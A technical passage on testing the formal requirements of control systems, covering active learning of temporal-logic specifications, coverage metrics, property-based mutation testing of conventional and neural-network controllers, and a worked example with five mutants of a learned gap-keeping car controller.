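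Good drivers also seldom let the gap become small. If none of the demonstrations contains a gap below 20 metres, they do not constrain τ. The mined formula would then be weakest in the situations where a network trained on the same recordings is least predictable.

A program can ask people about the cases that the demonstrations leave open. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a person label traces as acceptable or not, without reading any formula:

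1. Collect all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels so far.
2. Pick two of them and construct a trace that satisfies one and violates the other.
3. Ask the person whether this trace is acceptable.
4. Discard every formula that disagrees with the answer, and repeat until no two remaining formulas differ on any trace.

For the gap-keeping car, a drive in which the car takes 5 seconds to slow down satisfies the formula with τ = 6 but violates the one with τ = 3. An experienced driver who rejects that drive has ruled out the 6-second limit, which the mining loop on its own had accepted.

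Roy and Huang ran 5,540 experiments on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it identified every target. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 further labels on average, or 2.5 when it used only traces that were possible in a given environment. The person may also give a hint in ordinary language, such as that a robot should deliver an object after picking it up. In one example, the hint reduced the number of labels from 20 to 16.

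The formulas describe events that either happen or do not, without thresholds or time limits in seconds, so the figures do not apply to STL. According to Roy and Huang, Linard and Tůmová had earlier learned STL formulas by asking a teacher questions, but the teacher also had to judge whether a proposed formula was right.

In the experiments, a program simulated the person and labelled every trace according to the target formula. Real people may label similar drives differently on different days. Incorrect hints did not prevent the learner from identifying the target formula when it used them only to rank the candidates, but a single wrong label could permanently remove the intended formula, because the learner discards every candidate that disagrees with any answer.

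## Seeding faults to see whether the requirements notice

An engineer can also test a set of formulas by deliberately damaging the controller, rerunning the campaign and checking whether any formula fails. The changed copy is called a mutant. A test kills the mutant if it exposes the change, and the mutant survives if no test does. A mutant may survive because the tests were too weak, a formula is missing, or the change made no difference.

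### Altering a system that has passed

The method has a precedent in model checking. In *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi started from systems that a model checker had already proved correct. They call a part of a system uncovered if they can change it without making the specification false. Low coverage means that either the specification is incomplete or the system contains redundant parts.

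The simplest modification, credited to Hoskote and colleagues, flips one true-or-false signal in one state of the system. Suppose a circuit answers each request with one acknowledgement and also lights a "busy" lamp, and its only formula is always (request implies eventually acknowledgement). Flipping the acknowledgement makes the formula false, so that state is covered. Flipping the lamp signal has no effect on the formula, which does not mention the lamp. A tautology covers nothing, since no change to the system can make it false.

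Chockler and colleagues alter only signals that the system controls, because the environment can give an input any value. For the gap-keeping car, this means altering the controller but not the lead car.

Changing one thing at a time can miss parts that matter. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives an example in which several grants each satisfy the formula. Removing any one of them leaves the formula true, so none counts as covered, although together they are the reason it holds. Neural networks may have the same problem, because the other neurons can often compensate for the loss of one.

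### Killing a mutant by violating the formula

Ordinary mutation testing counts a mutant as killed if its output differs from the original's. That is too easy for a simulated control system, in which nearly every component computes something at every step, so most changes alter the output slightly. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2023), in *Property-Based Mutation Testing*, therefore tie the verdict to a formula. A test kills a mutant only if the original satisfies the formula on that test and the mutant violates it. Their score is:

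score = mutants killed / mutants that some possible test could kill

The denominator excludes equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, and mutants that behave differently but can never violate the formula when the original satisfies it.

Their experiments, which predate the recent work on learned controllers, used two conventional systems. One was an automatic transmission that must keep vehicle speed at or below 120 miles per hour and engine speed at or below 4500 revolutions per minute. The other was an aircraft elevator system with a requirement much like the one in the earlier elevator case study. A program made 60 mutants of the transmission and 100 of the elevator system, for example by adding noise to a signal, reversing its sign or replacing one comparison with another.

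Two methods generated the tests. One spread random inputs evenly over the permitted range, and the other ran a falsification search against each mutant.

| | Transmission, spread inputs | Transmission, falsification | Elevators, spread inputs | Elevators, falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants that a test could kill | 47 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Killed, if any difference in output counts | 47 (100%) | 46 (98%) | 74 (89%) | 70 (84%) |
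| Killed, if the mutant must violate the formula | 25 (53%) | 27 (57%) | 39 (47%) | 35 (42%) |

The falsification search did no better overall than the spread inputs, possibly because an input counts only if the original passes on it. Jin and colleagues found that a similar simulated transmission can exceed both limits, so an aggressive drive that violates the formula on the mutant may also violate it on the original.

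Bartocci and colleagues also ran a search that used the location of each fault to look for a test on which the mutant violated the formula and the original passed. It succeeded for all 47 transmission mutants, using 4 tests, and for all 83 elevator mutants, using 12. The formulas could therefore detect every seeded fault that changed the system's behaviour, so the low scores came from the tests rather than a missing formula. For the ten mutants with a replaced comparison, the robustness on every ordinary test was identical to the original's, so the change could not be detected from it.

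All 30 equivalent mutants came from one kind of change, which made a signal positive that was never negative.

### Mutants of a learned controller

Engineers can seed faults in a conventional controller by altering its lines of code or blocks. In a neural network, they can introduce faults before or after training.

| Fault added | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | wrong labels, missing or duplicated training data, an unsuitable learning rate, too few rounds of training | a new training run for each mutant |
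| After training | changed weights, blocked neurons, removed layers | no training |

DeepMutation, a 2018 tool, introduced both methods, according to Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. For reinforcement learning, *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) derives 15 kinds of mutation from faults that developers reported online. These mutations include training for fewer episodes and starting every episode from the same state. To seed a fault in a gap-keeping car trained by imitation, an engineer could delete all recordings with small gaps.

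Training is random, so two networks trained from the same data with different random seeds drive differently, and one may violate a formula that the other satisfies. A violation by a retrained mutant therefore does not show that the seeded fault caused it. Thomas and colleagues use a statistical rule:

1. Train ten copies of the original, each with its own random seed.
2. Train a mutant to match each copy, with the same seed and the same sequence of starting situations.
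3. Test both members of each pair and count their failures.
4. Apply Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of so large a difference if both were equally likely to fail. If it is below 5%, that pair counts as killed.
5. Discard pairs in which the original fails more often than the mutant. The mutant is killed if at least half of the remaining pairs are.

In a falsification campaign, a test can count as failed when the controller violates a formula. Suppose the original and the mutant each drive 50 tests and the original fails 2. If the mutant fails 8, four times as many, the probability of a difference at least this large between equally reliable controllers is about 9%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the pair survives. The pair counts as killed only if the mutant fails at least 10.

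*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that an earlier rule, based on the ratio between the rewards of the mutant and the original, could miss many mutants, especially those with small effects. Comparing whole distributions of rewards worked better.

Changing a network after training avoids retraining but not all the randomness. *MuFF* (2025) reports that the same kind of change, applied to the same network, can produce different mutants and significantly different scores. Each mutant is still easy to judge, because both it and the original network are fixed. If the simulation is deterministic and the mutant violates a formula that the original satisfies on the same test, the change caused the violation. An engineer who wants to examine the formulas rather than the training recipe can therefore start with these mutants.

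### Five mutants and two formulas

Suppose a learned gap-keeping controller has passed a campaign with two formulas, the original one and the progress requirement:

always(0, 20) (gap < 20 implies eventually(0, 3) speed < 10)

always(0, 20) (gap > 50 implies eventually(0, 5) speed > 15)

The campaign uses two of the earlier invented tests. In the slowdown test the lead car slows from 25 to about 7 metres per second, and in the mild test it hardly slows. The original controller's lowest robustness is 2 on the gap-keeping formula and 10 on the progress formula. The table gives each mutant's lowest robustness over both tests, again sampled every 3 seconds.

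| Mutant | Changed behaviour | Gap-keeping | Progress | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brakes late | **−1** | 10 | killed |
| 2 | slows to 12 m/s at the start and stays there | 20 | **−3** | killed |
| 3 | never speeds up | 2 | 10 | survives |
| 4 | never drives slower than 9.8 m/s | 0.2 | 10 | survives |
| 5 | none, after the removal of one neuron | 2 | 10 | survives |

At 9 seconds in the slowdown test, mutant 1 is 17.5 metres behind the lead car and travelling at 16 metres per second. Three seconds later it is still travelling at 11 metres per second. Mutant 2 drives like the fixed-speed policy from the discussion of training.

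The other three survive for different reasons:

- Mutant 3 is untested. Neither test requires the car to speed up, and the gap never exceeds 50 metres, so the antecedent of the progress formula stays false.
- Mutant 4 damages something that no formula mentions. In the slowdown test it brakes to 9.8 metres per second, which satisfies the gap-keeping formula, and then runs into the slower lead car after about 17 seconds.
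- Mutant 5 is equivalent. The missing neuron output zero for every reading the car can receive, so the network's commands are unchanged.

The scores do not separate mutants 3 and 5, which match the original on both formulas. Mutant 4 has the most dangerous fault of the three and still scores above zero. To tell such survivors apart, an engineer can work through these steps:

1. Compare the mutant's traces with the original's on every stored test.
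2. If they differ, decide whether people would object to the difference. If so, look for a formula that forbids it. If none does, write one. If one does but its antecedent never became true on the mutant's traces, add a test that triggers it.
3. If the traces are the same, search for an input on which the two controllers behave differently. If the search finds one, return to step 2 with that input.
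4. If it finds none, try to prove that the controllers are equivalent.

Mutant 4 is resolved at step 2 because its trace contains a collision that neither formula forbids. Adding the requirement `always(0, 20) gap > 0` kills it on the existing slowdown test.

Mutant 3 goes on to step 3. To expose it, a test can start the car at 12 metres per second, 40 metres behind a lead car that accelerates to 25 metres per second within 3 seconds. If the original reaches 15 metres per second by the third second and 21 by the sixth, it scores 6 on the progress formula. The mutant stays at 12 and scores −3.

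For mutant 5, a solver such as Reluplex may be able to prove that the neuron outputs zero over the whole range of readings. Without a proof, the engineer can only call the mutant "probably equivalent".

The two original tests kill two of the five mutants, for a mutation score of 40%. The score rises to 50% when the engineer excludes mutant 5, to 75% with the new test, and to 100% with the collision formula.

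The property-based score excludes mutant 4 from its denominator if no test can make the mutant violate either of the two original formulas while the original satisfies both. The score would then reach 100% after the new test, even though the crashing car would still be undetected. This is reasonable for judging tests against a given formula, but an engineer who wants to judge the specification should instead list the excluded mutants and look at what each one does.

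Not every such mutant needs a new formula. If mutant 4 had followed the lead car at 17 metres instead of 16, its behaviour would have been acceptable, and a formula strict enough to kill it would also have rejected good controllers.

Seeded faults can also expose a wrong formula. Mutant 1, which the engineer built to brake too late, would survive under the mistaken limit "speed < 15", and every mutant of the transmission would survive under the formula with the misplaced "implies".

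### Whether seeded faults resemble real ones

A high score is informative only if formulas that detect the seeded faults would also detect the faults that training produces. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on 86 reproducible bugs in deep-learning programs. For each bug, they made mutants of the corrected program and compared the test inputs that exposed the mutants with those that exposed the bug.

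Mutants made before training resembled the bugs more closely than those made after it. In 56 of the 86 cases, they had the highest typical chance that an input that kills the mutant also detects the bug, although Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in their favour. That chance was above one half for most kinds of mutation before training. The overlap, meaning the share of inputs exposing either the mutant or the bug that exposed both, was much smaller. It was typically about 0.15 to 0.25, and below 0.20 for mutants made after training.

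The programs in this study predicted on each input separately. In a closed loop, small errors can accumulate or the controller can correct them, so the figures may not apply to a network that drives a car.

Engineers can make the faults more realistic by copying known ones. *Mutation Testing of Simulink Cyber-Physical System Models* (Kavak, Kilincceker and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing mutations from a team's own record of bugs. For a learned controller, one candidate is the fault behind the humanoid robot that walked with its waist turned. The engineer would reproduce it by deleting one term from the reward and retraining, then check whether any formula fails.

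### Equivalent mutants and the cost of each campaign

Kavak and colleagues tried mutation testing on three conventional controllers from the production models of DUCO, a company that makes ventilation systems. A mutant was killed if one of the company's tests triggered one of its assertions, which are built-in checks of the expected behaviour.

| Controller | Tests | Mutants | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
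| Summation with limits | 5 | 89 | 73 (82%) |
| Scaling controller | 21 | 324 | 133 (41%) |
| Heating controller | 1 | 46 | 44 (96%) |

For the first controller, the tests covered every decision and condition in the model, but 16 mutants still survived. For the second, the best single test killed 130 mutants, and all 21 tests together killed only 133.

These scores are lower bounds because the 209 survivors include an unknown number of equivalent mutants, which Kavak and colleagues had to identify by hand. Most equivalent mutants came from three kinds of change. One switched a block from ordinary to matrix multiplication, which makes no difference when the block multiplies by a single number. Filtering out that case took little computation. A more general method, comparing each survivor with the original on a large set of generated inputs, took too long on large models.

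Thomas and colleagues use a similar approximation for learned controllers. They replay the starting situations from training and discard a mutant as probably equivalent if none of them kills it. This is risky for a specification, because if the training situations never required the car to speed up, mutant 3 would look equivalent there too and be discarded. Thomas and colleagues also discard mutants that fail in more than 90% of the situations that the original handles, since almost any test would kill those and raise the score.

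The computation required grows quickly. With the falsification competition's budget of 1,500 simulations per formula, testing 100 mutants against two formulas could take up to 300,000 simulations. Retraining each mutant ten times would add 1,000 training runs and raise the maximum to 3 million simulations. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) argues that mutation testing can scale only with fewer mutants, and that some mutants are too easily killed to be informative.

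An engineer can save simulations by first replaying the stored tests on each mutant, stopping at the first violation, and then running a new search only on the mutants that survive. At DUCO, running all 21 tests on the 324 mutants of the scaling controller took 3.6 hours on a laptop. Starting with the test that killed the most mutants and dropping those mutants would have avoided about 38% of the runs. Most of the remaining time would have gone to the 191 survivors, since each has to go through every test.
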